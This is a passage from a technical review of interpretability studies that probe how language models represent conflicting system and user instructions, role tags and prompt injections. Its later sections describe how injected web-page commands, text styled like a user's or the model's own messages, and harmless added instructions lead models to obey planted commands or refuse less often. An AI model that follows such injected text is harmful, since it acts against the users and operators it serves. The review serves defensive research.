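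### The angle depends on the inner product

An inner product is a rule that assigns lengths and angles to vectors. Multiplying matching entries and adding the products is only one such rule, and it treats every number in the activation as having the same scale. Under this rule, the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If a network stores the first number at three times its former size, they become (3, 1) and (3, −1), which have a cosine of 0.8. The network can still behave exactly as before if the next layer divides that number by 3.

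Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, show that this freedom exists inside attention. Attention computes its weights by comparing two sets of vectors, called queries and keys. Transforming the queries by any invertible matrix and applying the compensating transformation to the keys leaves the weights of standard attention unchanged. Angles among queries, or among keys, therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. This transformation doesn't change the residual stream, so angles measured there are more reliable. But those angles still describe only one trained network, and Yao and colleagues argue that a more general claim requires showing that they are stable across training runs.

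The stretching example also shows why comparing a probe with a difference in means requires care. Tripling the first number triples the difference in means along it, but a probe must cut its weight on that number to a third to give the same reading.

In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed a principled choice of inner product, the causal inner product. It makes two concepts orthogonal when the model can vary one freely without the other, as with a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the method transforms the model's context vectors and output-word vectors into one shared space without changing any output probability. According to Yao and colleagues, Golechha and colleagues then objected that near-orthogonality arises anyway in high dimensions and that whitening, which rescales the data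 so that they vary equally in every direction, can induce it.

The objection matters for instructions because any two directions that don't lie along the same line are orthogonal under some inner product. Showing that two directions are orthogonal is therefore meaningless unless the researcher chose the inner product beforehand, for a reason unrelated to the result.

More recent work uses the test data to define the inner product. The Mahalanobis cosine replaces u·v with uᵀΣv and calculates the lengths in the same way, where Σ is now the covariance across all the test data instead of within classes. It equals the correlation between the two probes' readings. In the two-number example with the longer class difference, it raises the cosine between the probes from 0.20 to 0.87, which better reflects that both read the same signal. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used it to predict how well a probe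 trained on one dataset would work on another. Across three models and 24 datasets, it accounted for at least 93% of the variation in performance in every condition, while the ordinary cosine accounted for as little as 6%. The fit was looser, at 79%, when they used differences in means as the reference.

The correlation between two probes' readings depends on which prompts the researcher chose. If an instruction to write JSON is in force exactly when an instruction to write prose is not, readings of the two instructions' statuses will be perfectly correlated, even if the model stores them along orthogonal axes. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) proves more generally that orthogonality between two directions implies nothing about whether their readings are statistically independent. A study of competing instructions should report both the ordinary cosine and the Mahalanobis cosine, because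 the first can miss a signal that two probes share and the second can show a shared signal that comes from the design of the prompts.

### Controls for probes

Shuffling the labels is the simplest control. A probe trained on shuffled labels should perform at chance on new prompts, and in Balp-Straffon and colleagues' data it did, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.494 to 0.498, where chance is 0.5. This control detects overfitting and errors in the code, but not a misleading difference between the classes, because shuffling removes that difference along with the real one.

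A baseline built from prompt features is better in that respect. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a classifier without using activations. Its only inputs were which pair of instructions the prompt contained, which one was in the system prompt and what style each had. It still predicted whether the model would follow the system or the user with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, since some conflicts nearly always end the same way. A probe on activations that reached 0.80 might therefore be detecting only these features of the prompt.

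A stronger approach keeps the text identical and changes only its label or surroundings. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) kept a question and a proposed answer fixed and varied the instruction about how to judge them, for instance asking for "Yes" or "No" in one prompt and "A" or "B" in another. For each question, they subtracted the activation under one instruction from the activation under the other. The leading directions of these differences form a small subspace, typically with eight dimensions, that tracks how the model has to express its judgement. Jang and colleagues chose the number of dimensions by checking which directions recurred in both halves of the data.

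They then removed the part of a correctness probe that lay in this subspace. The original probe had an AUROC of 0.815 when the prompt asked whether the answer was correct, but 0.650 when it asked whether the answer was incorrect. The altered probe reached 0.802 on the second question, close to the 0.805 of a probe trained on it directly. Removing a random subspace of the same size did not have this effect, nor did removing the directions that best identified the instruction. These comparisons make it much more likely that the subspace captures something specific. However, Jang and colleagues were separating an instruction from a judgement, and each of their prompts contained only one instruction, which was always in force.

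The incorrectness question also tested transfer, because it was not used to find the subspace for that task. For competing instructions, a transfer test should use instructions that the probe was not trained on. A probe that separates prompts where the model follows the JSON instruction from prompts where it follows the prose instruction may only be detecting that the model is about to write a curly bracket. If the probe detects the status of an instruction, it should also work when the conflict is between past and present tense.

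A probe's failure to transfer does not by itself show that the model has separate representations. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that probes for ordinary kinds of truth performed almost at chance, at about 0.55 AUROC, on lies told to please a user. But a single probe trained on every kind of truth and lie worked well on all of them, so there was a shared direction that the narrower probes had missed.

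Two directions can be orthogonal even when they share a signal. Marks and Tegmark found that in the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was orthogonal to the one for the same statements with "not" inserted. They suggest that each direction mixed truth with a second feature, such as how closely the city and the country are associated, which correlates positively with truth in the plain statements and negatively in the negated ones.

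The same could easily happen with instructions. Suppose an instruction's representation gains (1, 0) if the instruction is in force and (0, 1) if it comes first in the prompt.

- In one set of prompts, the instruction in force always comes first. The difference between the instruction in force and the other one is (1, 1).
- In another set, the instruction in force always comes second, and the difference is (1, −1).

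These are exactly orthogonal. A researcher might conclude that the model represents authority differently in the two sets, even though the signal that an instruction is in force is identical in both.

### Orthogonal directions with the same function

Two directions may serve the same function even when they are accurately measured as orthogonal. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a probe to tell true from false statements across all their domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated the process. The first five directions were orthogonal to one another, yet each classified truth well in every domain.

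A 2024 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small model whose activations have 2,048 numbers, produced a more extreme case. It started with a vector that made the model answer in program code when added to its activations. An optimiser then searched for other vectors that had the same effect on activations eight layers later, with each new vector orthogonal to all the previous ones. More than 800 of them made the model answer a non-programming question with code. Any two of these vectors have a cosine of zero, so someone who compared them might report two unrelated mechanisms.

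It isn't clear why so many of these vectors exist. The new ones had to be much longer than the original and stopped working when shortened to its length of 7, so they may rely on inputs that the model never produces by itself. Another suggestion is that each contains a little of one true "code" direction. The amount is limited because the squared cosines between one direction and a set of mutually orthogonal ones sum to at most 1. With 800 such vectors, the typical cosine with the shared direction can be no more than about 0.035, so a vector of length 20 would push the model only about 0.7 along that direction.

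Two directions at right angles can still affect each other in later layers. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that intervening on one of two orthogonal directions for refusing a request changed how strongly the model represented the other.

### Crossing content with status

Two instructions can also be represented at right angles because of their content, whether or not they differ in status. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, trained a toy network to compress 40 features into 12 numbers. The features came in two groups of 20, and at most one from each group was active at a time. After training, features from different groups were orthogonal, while features within a group overlapped. If language models behave similarly, JSON and prose should share a subspace for formats, because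 an answer normally has only one format, and JSON and French should be orthogonal, because they often occur together. A right angle between a format instruction in force and a language instruction not in force would then be no evidence that the model separates instructions by status.

The hypothesis from neuroscience therefore needs a comparison of the same content under both statuses. A prompt could contain a target instruction, which asks for either JSON or prose, and a rival that asks for a bulleted list. One further line would say which of the two applies. The experimenter would vary four things independently:

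- the content of the target instruction
- its status, in force or not
- its position, before or after the rival
- its role, system or user

With two options each, this gives 16 kinds of prompt, each of which should appear with many tasks and wordings. Role and status normally go together, but the line about which instruction applies can separate them, as when a system prompt leaves the choice of format to the user. The position of that line also matters because attention runs only backwards. The line can affect activations at the target instruction's own tokens if it is at the start of the prompt, but not if it is at the end.

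The researcher would subtract the average activation for prose targets from the average for JSON targets, once where the target is in force and once where it isn't. The table gives a simple example of what each arrangement would produce.

| Arrangement | JSON minus prose, in force | JSON minus prose, not in force | Cosine | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mark for status | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
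| Suppression | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 1 | 0.25 |
| Move to another subspace | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | 0 | 1 |

In the top row, the model adds the same mark to every instruction in force, along some third direction, and the subtraction cancels it. A probe could read status perfectly, and the direction for status could be orthogonal to the direction for content, even if the content had not moved. Many results that seem to show separation would fit this row. Only the bottom row matches the idea that irrelevant information is represented just as strongly but along a different direction.

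Strong suppression can look like such a move. When the second difference shrinks almost to nothing, mostly noise remains, and its cosine with the first difference will be close to zero. Split-half reliability distinguishes the two cases, because a signal that has moved is as repeatable as before. The cosine between the two statuses should also be clearly lower than the reliability of each difference, and lower than the cosine that results from changing only position or role. Otherwise status has no special effect. The result should then hold for instructions that were not used to choose the token and layer.

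One remaining confound is that an instruction in force usually determines the answer. At the last token, the first difference may therefore reflect the model's preparation to write JSON rather than its record of the instruction. Models that often obey the wrong instruction help separate the two, because they provide prompts in which the target instruction is in force but the model ignores it. Instructions that remain in force without affecting the current answer, such as the one about refund forms, also help.

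A brief literature search found no language-model study that crosses all four factors. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) uses a related comparison for statements, measuring how added context changes the angle and length of a model's truth vectors. In models of about two billion parameters, Huang and Hahn found separate subspaces for using information from the prompt and using knowledge stored in training. Balp-Straffon and colleagues crossed content with role and added a condition in which both instructions came from the user. But in their system–user conflicts, the system's instruction always came first and had authority, so a difference between the two instructions' representations could reflect role, position or status.

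## Reading out conflicts between system and user instructions

Two studies recorded activations from prompts in which a system instruction and a user instruction conflict, and trained probes to predict which one the model would follow. The probes predicted this well in both studies, but that doesn't show that the model also keeps the instruction it doesn't follow. Two more recent projects come closer to showing this.

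### Four framings of a conflict

Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, built 120,000 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with a task and two incompatible instructions. In one example, the user asks why Star Wars is so popular and wants fewer than five sentences, but the system prompt calls for at least ten. In other prompts, the instructions conflict over the answer's language, word count, or use of certain keywords.

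Each conflict appeared in four framings. In the first, one instruction came from the system and the other from the user. In the other three, the user's message contained both instructions and attributed them to sources of unequal standing: a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. Zeng calls the instruction with the higher standing primary and the other secondary.

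Zeng labelled each answer by whether it followed the primary instruction, the secondary one, or neither, as when an answer mixed two languages. Zeng then trained logistic regression probes to predict this label from activations at the last token of the prompt. Each framing had separate probes for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in every layer. The AUROC rose steeply through the early layers, levelled off around layer 10 and was above 0.89 in all framings. Zeng concludes that the model forms its decision early, and that the signal appears earlier and is stronger for conflicts between system and user than for social conflicts.

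An AUROC of 0.89 is less impressive here than it sounds, because a classifier could score well above the usual baseline of 0.5 without using the activations. Zeng used a micro-averaged AUROC, which pools every combination of a prompt and a label and measures how often a correct label outscores an incorrect one, with ties counting half. Suppose 80% of answers follow the secondary instruction and each of the other two labels accounts for 10%. A classifier could always give the three labels scores of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The correct label would score 0.8 for 80% of prompts, and 90% of incorrect labels would score 0.1, so the correct label would score higher in 72% of comparisons. Another 26% would be ties, giving an AUROC of 0.85.

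Zeng doesn't report such a baseline. The system–user outcomes may well be this lopsided, since Llama followed the system instruction in only a tenth of the conflict trials run by Balp-Straffon and colleagues. That imbalance could partly explain why the signal appears stronger for these conflicts.

### Zeng's near-zero cosines

Zeng next compared the probes' directions across framings. At layer 12, where performance had levelled off, the cosines were as follows.

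| Outcome the probe detects | System–user probe with each social probe | Social probes with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Primary instruction followed | 0.02, 0.03, −0.02 | 0.13, 0.10, 0.11 |
| Secondary instruction followed | −0.03, 0.01, −0.03 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.09 |
| Neither followed | 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 | 0.07, 0.06, 0.06 |

Zeng infers that system–user conflicts and social conflicts lie in orthogonal subspaces. At all three places where Zeng took readings, every cosine with a system–user probe was between −0.05 and 0.05, and every cosine between two social probes was between 0.05 and 0.17. This pattern also fits the model's behaviour, because Llama obeys a majority far more readily than it obeys a system prompt.

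But random directions would also give cosines like 0.02, 0.03 and −0.02, which are all within two standard deviations of zero (one standard deviation is about 0.016 for this model). The cosines among the social probes do need explaining. By the same standard, 0.13 is eight standard deviations from zero, although it would be little more than one if the activations had only about 100 effective dimensions. The positive finding, if there is one, is that the three social framings share something.

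What all three share may just be the prompt format, since they put both instructions into the user's message, with similar layouts, and the system–user prompts don't. Noise may also contribute. If Llama seldom obeyed the system prompt, the system–user probes had few examples of obedience to learn from, and Zeng reports no split-half reliability for them.

Even a well-established right angle between these probes wouldn't show that the model keeps competing instructions apart. Zeng compares a probe for whether the system's instruction will win in one set of prompts with a probe for whether the chief executive's instruction will win in another. Neither probe's direction represents an instruction, and the two conflicts never occur in the same prompt. The angle between the primary and secondary probes within a single framing wouldn't help either, because their labels exclude each other and training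 therefore tends to give the probes different directions regardless of what the model does with the instructions.

### How each instruction affects the first word

Zeng's other analysis, logit attribution, does measure the two instructions separately. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Attention's direct contribution to that score is a sum over earlier tokens, so a researcher can calculate how much each prompt token contributed.

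Zeng did this for the first token of the answer. For each set of attention weights in each layer, Zeng measured how much the vector that attention brings from each earlier token raises or lowers the predicted token's score. The sum of these effects over the primary instruction's tokens is C₁, and the sum over the secondary instruction's tokens is C₂. The primary instruction's share is C₁/(C₁ + C₂), and the secondary's is the remainder. When the shares have opposite signs, one instruction raises the predicted token's score and the other lowers it, which Zeng counts as the model detecting the conflict.

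By this measure, Llama detected 25.6% of the conflicts between system and user, and the system had the positive share in 10.9% of those. It detected 16.4% of the conflicts between a majority and a minority, and the majority had the positive share in 71.7% of those. Zeng takes this to mean that the model detects system–user conflicts more often than majority–minority ones but fails to resolve them in the system's favour.

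The measure can identify the wrong winner, because dividing by a negative total reverses the signs of the shares. Suppose the system's instruction raises the predicted token's score by 1 and the user's lowers it by 3. The total is −2, so the system's share is −0.5 and the user's is 1.5. The user therefore counts as the winner, even though the user's instruction pushed against the token that the model chose. Zeng does not say how often the total was negative. The detection rate is unaffected, because the signs still differ.

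The first token can also be a poor guide to the rest of the answer. In one of Zeng's examples, the system prompt required French, and the user asked for an English blog post about a trip to Japan. Llama apologised in English for being able to respond only in French, then wrote the post in French. With the languages swapped, it apologised in French and wrote the post in English. Both times, the first word was in the language the user requested, although the post followed the system prompt. These answers are decent evidence that the model still had access to both instructions when it began to write, since it addressed the user's instruction while carrying out the system prompt's.

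### Separating the system role from the instruction

Llama might favour the user's instruction because of the user's role, or only because it prefers the later of two instructions. To tell these apart, Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave each of their eight models the same 41 pairs of instructions under four conditions:

- A: one instruction in the system prompt, with only the task in the user's message
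- B: one instruction in the user's message, with no system prompt
- C: opposing instructions, one from the system and one from the user
- D: both opposing instructions in the user's message

Conditions A and B confirmed that the models could follow each instruction alone. In condition C, system compliance ranged from 10% to 96%. Condition D measures how often a model follows the first of two conflicting instructions when neither has a higher role. Subtracting that rate from the rate in condition C, with the plainest wording in both, gives the effect of moving the first instruction into the system prompt.

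The move raised compliance by 45 percentage points in Gemma-4-31B, a model from Google, by 20 in gpt-oss-20b and by 19 in the smaller Gemma-4-E4B. It made almost no difference in two other Gemma models. One of them, Gemma-3-27B, has no separate system role in its prompt format, which adds the system prompt to the user's message. Compliance fell by 15 points in Qwen2.5-7B and by 26 and 29 points in the two Llama models.

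The largest fall was in Llama-3.1-8B. If that model's behavior didn't depend on where an instruction came from, conditions C and D should have given about the same result. Instead, it followed an instruction less often when the instruction was in the system prompt. It isn't clear whether this was due to the change in role tags, the greater distance between the instruction and the user's task, or both.

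### Predicting which side wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained probes on Llama's activations at the last token of the prompt. In half the trials the model went on to follow the system instruction, and in the other half it followed the user's. Balanced accuracy peaked at 0.81 for the difference in means, 0.92 for logistic regression and 0.97 for the mass-mean probe.

They expect high accuracy, because a model that sometimes follows the system instruction and sometimes the user's must represent the difference somewhere. The useful comparison is therefore with the 0.80 accuracy that their classifier reached from features of the prompt alone. The mass-mean probe beats this by 17 points, and the difference in means beats it by one point.

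A stricter baseline might shrink the probe's 17-point advantage. The baseline classifier uses logistic regression, which adds up a separate score for each feature, such as which pair of instructions the prompt contains and which role gives each one. Suppose a model always answers in English rather than Spanish and uses numbered lists rather than bullets, whichever role asks for them. The first arrangement puts English and bullets in the system prompt, and the second puts them in the user's message. In the first, the model follows the system prompt on language and the user on list format. In the second, it does the reverse. Neither the pair nor the arrangement alone predicts which role the model follows, so the classifier would do no better than chance, although a table of the four cases would be right every time. Some of the probe's advantage could come from preferences like these, and Balp-Straffon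 and colleagues report no baseline that includes them.

The replications on other models are weaker evidence than their scores suggest, because only Llama's 0.97 comes from an activation that precedes the answer. The best probe reached 0.951 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 on gpt-oss-20b, which is 20 and 16 points above their baselines. But the Qwen score comes from the last generated token, when the answer is already complete, and an activation at the end of a JSON object will almost certainly show that the model wrote JSON. The gpt-oss score comes from the first generated token.

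Probes for Qwen and gpt-oss also transferred badly between kinds of instruction. When Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained a probe on one category of conflict and tested it on another, its average balanced accuracy was 0.50 for Qwen, which is chance, and 0.56 for gpt-oss. Testing within the same category gave averages of only 0.68 and 0.65, far below the headline figures. Smaller training sets may explain part of that drop. The headline probes may also rely heavily on recognising which conflict the prompt contains. Neither result suggests that the probes detect a general signal that the system instruction will prevail.

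Probes trained at the end of the system prompt on Qwen or gpt-oss were at chance when tested at later tokens, with accuracies of 0.47 to 0.53. However, probes tested at the position where they were trained stayed accurate, apparently including those at the end of the system prompt. At that token, the model has not yet processed the user's message, so it can't have compared the two instructions. The probe can only be using the system's instruction and its wording, which are often enough to predict how the conflict will end.

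### One outcome, three directions

The three probes predict the same outcome, but the average absolute cosine similarities between them are low. The table gives these averages, taken across layers at the last prompt token, for all three models.

| Pair of probes | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means and mass-mean | 0.022 | 0.052 | 0.031 |
| Difference in means and logistic regression | 0.069 | 0.111 | 0.049 |
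| Mass-mean and logistic regression | 0.296 | 0.334 | 0.367 |

Pairs of random directions in Llama's activations would have an average absolute cosine of about 0.012, not far below the 0.022 in the first row. Balp-Straffon and colleagues describe the probes as three perpendiculars to the same boundary between the classes. A flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction, so the probes must have different boundaries. These boundaries classify most prompts the same way because of how the activations are spread out.

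The Llama probes show that low cosines can't rule out a shared signal, because probes for the same outcome had cosines near zero. Arguments that low cosines indicate separate information are still common. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) estimated directions for correct answers on three sets of questions in five models. For the smaller Llama and Qwen models, all absolute cosines between these directions were below 0.16, which the paper interprets as "effectively independent subspaces". It argues that a single general concept of correctness would have made the directions align strongly.

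The comparison of methods by Balp-Straffon and colleagues is relevant to Zeng's results even though Zeng used logistic regression throughout, because changing the prompts can have the same effect as changing the method. The direction that logistic regression finds depends on the signal and also on whatever else varies in the activations. Suppose that obeying the primary instruction shifts a two-number activation by (1, 1) in each of two framings. The numbers also vary for other reasons, with variances of 100 and 1 in the first framing and 1 and 100 in the second. Dividing the shift by the variances gives probe directions of (0.01, 1) and (1, 0.01), and with enough data logistic regression would find much the same directions. Their cosine is 0.02, the same as one of Zeng's figures, although the signal is identical in the two framings. Zeng's conflicts could therefore share a signal despite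 the reported cosines, although this example doesn't show that they do.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports cosine similarity more usefully, because it gives a scale. Similarity to the paper's refusal direction averaged 0.57 for requests that the model refused and −0.14 for requests that it accepted, so readers can see why the paper calls a similarity of 0.1 low.

### The winner and the loser

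Both conflict studies label each prompt by what the model went on to do. On a prompt where the user wins, an accurate probe therefore predicts that the user will win, whether or not the system's JSON instruction is still intact somewhere in the activations. Balp-Straffon and colleagues conclude that the process of choosing between instructions "can be readable even when it loses at the output layer". But their probe detects the result of that process, which by definition matches the output, so it cannot show that the model still represented the system instruction as one to obey when the user won.

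A model can also reach the same wrong result in different ways. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* sorts failures by the first step that goes wrong in the model's written reasoning. The model may omit or misstate an instruction that should count. It may state the instructions correctly but misjudge which ones apply. Or it may judge that correctly and still write an answer that doesn't comply. An outcome probe can give the same reading in all three cases, although only the first suggests that the model lost an instruction. The written reasoning distinguishes the three cases if it reflects what the model computes.

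To find the instruction a model didn't follow in its activations, a researcher needs a separate probe for each competing instruction. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this design for worked examples instead of instructions. A model is given a few examples of an unknown arithmetic operation and has to infer the operation, but one of the examples may be corrupted, meaning that it follows a different rule. For each operation, the researchers trained a probe to detect whether any of the examples used it. Half of the 600 training prompts contained the operation, in one to four of their four examples, and the other half didn't. In prompts with a corrupted example, they then read the probes for the correct and the corrupted rule separately. Both readings can be high at once, which an outcome probe doesn't allow.

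Researchers could do the same for JSON and prose by training one probe to detect each instruction and testing the probes on prompts that contain both. If both probes gave high readings at the last token, even on trials where the model answered in prose, the JSON instruction would still be decodable there. It would then be worth measuring the angle between the two probes' directions.

Some models mention the instruction they don't follow, which is cruder evidence that it is still available to them. Gemma-3-27B commented on the contradiction in 34% of its answers in condition C, so it must have had access to both instructions while writing those answers. Yet it did not treat the system instruction as having more authority, since it followed that instruction about as often as it followed the first of two instructions from the user.

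### Harmless instructions that weaken refusal

The neuroscience experiments test whether irrelevant information affects a decision. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 ICML paper, addresses a similar question for language models. It reports that adding neutral instructions to a harmful request makes models of various types and sizes less likely to refuse it. An instruction such as a formatting rule should not affect whether a request is harmful, so the models are failing to ignore irrelevant information.

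In one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers used differences in means to find subspaces related to refusal, harm and instructions. Across layers, some of the information about harm and instructions in these subspaces overlapped and some was separate. Based on the monkey recordings and the flanker models, one would expect partial overlap together with interference. However, the researchers did not vary the amount of overlap to see whether refusals changed with it. The neutral instructions also differ from an instruction that loses a conflict, because nothing overrides them. The model can obey them and still refuse the harmful part.

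The researchers also found evidence that neutral instructions change the geometry of refusal. A steering vector computed from prompts without such instructions did not restore refusal in prompts that included them, although some vectors related to instructions and unrelated to refusal did. The presence probes described above could have a similar problem, because a direction estimated from prompts that contain only the JSON instruction may not be the right one in a prompt that also asks for prose. A weak reading there could mean that the representation changed direction rather than weakened.

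### Recovering a list of instructions

*PRISM* instead translates activations into text. It records the residual stream at layer 16 of Qwen3.5-9B for the last 128 tokens of an answer. A trained linear map converts these activations into inputs for a second copy of the model, which has small added components. This copy lists the instructions the first copy was given, without access to the prompt or the answer. It was trained first on about 280,000 prompts with lists of their instructions, then with reinforcement learning that rewarded recovered instructions and penalised invented ones.

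On 1,000 test prompts of kinds absent from training, it recovered 77% of the instructions on average, and 2% of the items it listed had no support in the prompt or answer. It recovered 68% of the instructions that an attacker had planted in documents and other material, compared with 54% for GPT-5.5, which read only the text of the answers. The activations therefore seem to add information beyond the text of the answers, although the comparison is not perfectly even because only the first reader was trained for this task.

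For these tests, the researchers kept only attacks that had worked, so the results don't show whether instructions can be decoded when the model declines to follow them. A further test, on Qwen3.5-9B, showed that they can. The model carried out none of 1,500 harmful requests from WildJailbreak, a public collection, and only 9 of 300 prompts from DeceptionBench, which tests for deceptive behaviour. *PRISM* still recovered 62% of the adversarial instructions in the first set and 87% in the second, using activations recorded mostly during refusals.

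A refused request is easier to read out than a losing instruction, though. A refusal usually concerns the request and may repeat much of it, so the wording of the answer can reveal the instruction. A model that answers in prose despite an instruction to use JSON need not mention JSON. The researchers report no text-only comparison for these two collections.

The researchers also tested how much could be recovered from the answer alone. They kept each answer fixed and extracted its activations again while preventing the answer's tokens from attending to the prompt. Recovery fell from 77% to 54% on average, and from 69% to 41% for the prompts with planted instructions. Much of the information was therefore available from the answer, but direct access to the prompt added a good deal more. The researchers caution that both this test and a related one put the reader in unfamiliar conditions and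 don't separate the two sources precisely.

Recovering an instruction also doesn't show that it had any effect, because the answer's tokens can attend to an instruction without using it. PRISM produces text, so it gives no directions to compare, and because it reads 128 activations at once, it doesn't show that any single activation contained two instructions.

The low rate of invented instructions is less reassuring for competing instructions than for other kinds. The scoring rules don't count an item as invented if the prompt contains the same type of constraint with a different value. If a list included "at least ten sentences" when the prompt asked for "fewer than five", it would lose credit for recovery, but the item would not count as invented. Conflicting instructions often differ only in that value.

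*PRISM* also covers 24,953 prompts from three public collections of prompt injections, with an average recovery of 77%. The researchers do not separate attacks that worked from attacks that the model ignored, so the results do not directly compare followed and unfollowed instructions. The labels record only what each prompt contained, so if PRISM listed both the JSON and the prose instruction, the list would not show which one the model treated as in force. As a next step, the researchers propose labelling whether the model followed, refused or ignored each instruction.

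## Whether models mark who is speaking

The same words can be an instruction the model should follow or text it should only read. "Reply in Spanish" governs the answer if the user writes it, but is just content if it appears in a web page the user wants summarised. To treat the two differently, a model needs some record of where the words came from. That record could come from the role tags or from how the text sounds, and Ye and colleagues built probes to find out which matters more.

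### Probes that can learn only the tags

Real conversations are poor training data for such a probe. User messages have user tags and also sound like user messages, so the probe could learn to detect either the tags or the style. Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of web text, none of them from a chat, and tagged a copy of each for every role: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's own reasoning. The words were identical, so only the tags could make the copies' activations differ systematically. Some chat formats force the assistant's text to come later than the rest, so for those the researchers added random filler before the other copies to keep position from revealing the role.

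Each probe is a logistic regression that takes one token's activation at one layer and outputs a probability for each role. The researchers applied the probes to a two-turn conversation in which gpt-oss-20b gives advice on growing tomatoes. They tested the conversation with the correct tags, with no tags, and with everything inside user tags. The table shows the average probability the probes assigned to the original role of each kind of text.

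| Text | Correct tags | No tags | All in user tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User's messages | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant's answers | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The reasoning scored only 2% on the user role when placed inside user tags. Ye and colleagues conclude that style overrides labels and that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space".

One conversation is weak evidence, especially since both of its reasoning passages begin with "The user wants". The researchers therefore repeated the test on 200 conversations and four models, this time putting everything inside tool tags. The results for the users' messages were as follows.

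| Model | User score in user tags | User score in tool tags | Tool score in tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

If tags determined these scores, the middle column would be near 0% and the last near 100%. Assistant-style text kept its role even more strongly, scoring between 85% and 98% on the assistant role when placed inside tool tags. The pattern also held across layers, so it is not specific to one conversation or one developer's models, although the largest of the four models has only about 120 billion parameters.

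### What a probe trained on neutral text can show

These results are good evidence that style moves activations in the same direction as tags do, but much weaker evidence that the model no longer represents the tags.

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it accurately identified the tags around new passages of neutral text, so the model's representations of those passages must carry information about the tags. On styled text, the tags' effect looks larger as a ratio than in percentage points. In gpt-oss-120b, moving users' messages into tool tags lowers the user score by only three points, but the ratio of the average user score to the average tool score falls from about 23:1 to 8:1. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it falls from about 20:1 to 4:1. Ye and colleagues describe tags as "weak offsets" to style, which implies that the tags still add some information.

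The probe may also be the wrong one for recovering that information. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, and that user tags add (1, 1) to it relative to tool tags, while a user-like style adds (3, 0). Neutral text then lies at (0, 0) in tool tags and (1, 1) in user tags. A probe trained on neutral text might add the two numbers and classify any sum above 1 as user text. User-like text in tool tags lies at (3, 0), so the probe confidently misclassifies it as user text. The second number still identifies the tag perfectly, whatever the style. Training did not teach the probe to ignore the first number, because style never differed between the roles in the training data.

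Ye and colleagues allow for this in a footnote, where they write that tags and style share a feature "up to overlapping linear projections". A more direct test would be to train a probe to identify the tags, using text in many styles with every style appearing inside every tag, and then try the probe on a new style. If it still identified the tags, the model would be marking the source after all, and the failure would lie in how later layers use the mark.

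The second condition for accepting a probe may also favour sensitivity to style. The probe had to identify roles in real conversations, where tags and style agree, so responding to style could only help it pass. Without tags, a model has only the text to go by, so the scores without tags are not a sign of confusion.

The model's behaviour also supports the conclusion. Besides an attack in which untrusted text imitates the model's own reasoning, the paper examines ordinary commands hidden in web pages. In 1,000 trials with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers kept the hidden command fixed and varied the text around it. The model carried out the command in 2% of trials in the group with the lowest user scores and 70% in the group with the highest. The surrounding text might influence compliance in other ways and raise the user score as a side effect. Even so, every command arrived through the tool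 channel, and the surrounding text should have made little difference if the model relied on an intact record of this.

The score for the system role depends on position as well as style. It declines from the beginning of a system prompt to its end, and inserting more system tags doesn't restore it. Ye and colleagues suggest that this decline is why long system prompts lose priority. If so, a model might give an instruction about refund forms less priority in the last paragraph of a long system prompt than in the first.

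### Embedded instructions that models follow or ignore

Even if a model does not reliably mark the source of an instruction, its activations might still show whether it will follow the instruction. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five possible signs of this in two open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Each prompt contained a task, such as summarising a document, followed by external content that sometimes included an instruction conflicting with the task. Both parts were in the user's message under plain-text labels, so role tags could not distinguish them.

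The researchers gave each model 2,000 prompts with embedded instructions and had another language model judge whether the answers followed them. Qwen followed 800 and Gemma 569. They then computed five scores for each prompt:

- Attention diversion measures how far attention at the end of the prompt shifts from the task to the external content.
- The exposure probe, which comes from research on agents, estimates from the activation just before the answer whether the model has just received an embedded instruction.
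- The role score measures how much the external content resembles system text to a role probe.
- The concept readout translates activations into words that the model is disposed to produce, and a classifier then looks for words such as "fake" and "injection".
- The final-token presence probe is a classifier trained on the last token of prompts with and without embedded instructions.

The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each group of prompts from the same 1,000 harmless ones.

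| Signal | Qwen, followed | Qwen, ignored | Gemma, followed | Gemma, ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention diversion | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role score | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Final-token presence probe | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

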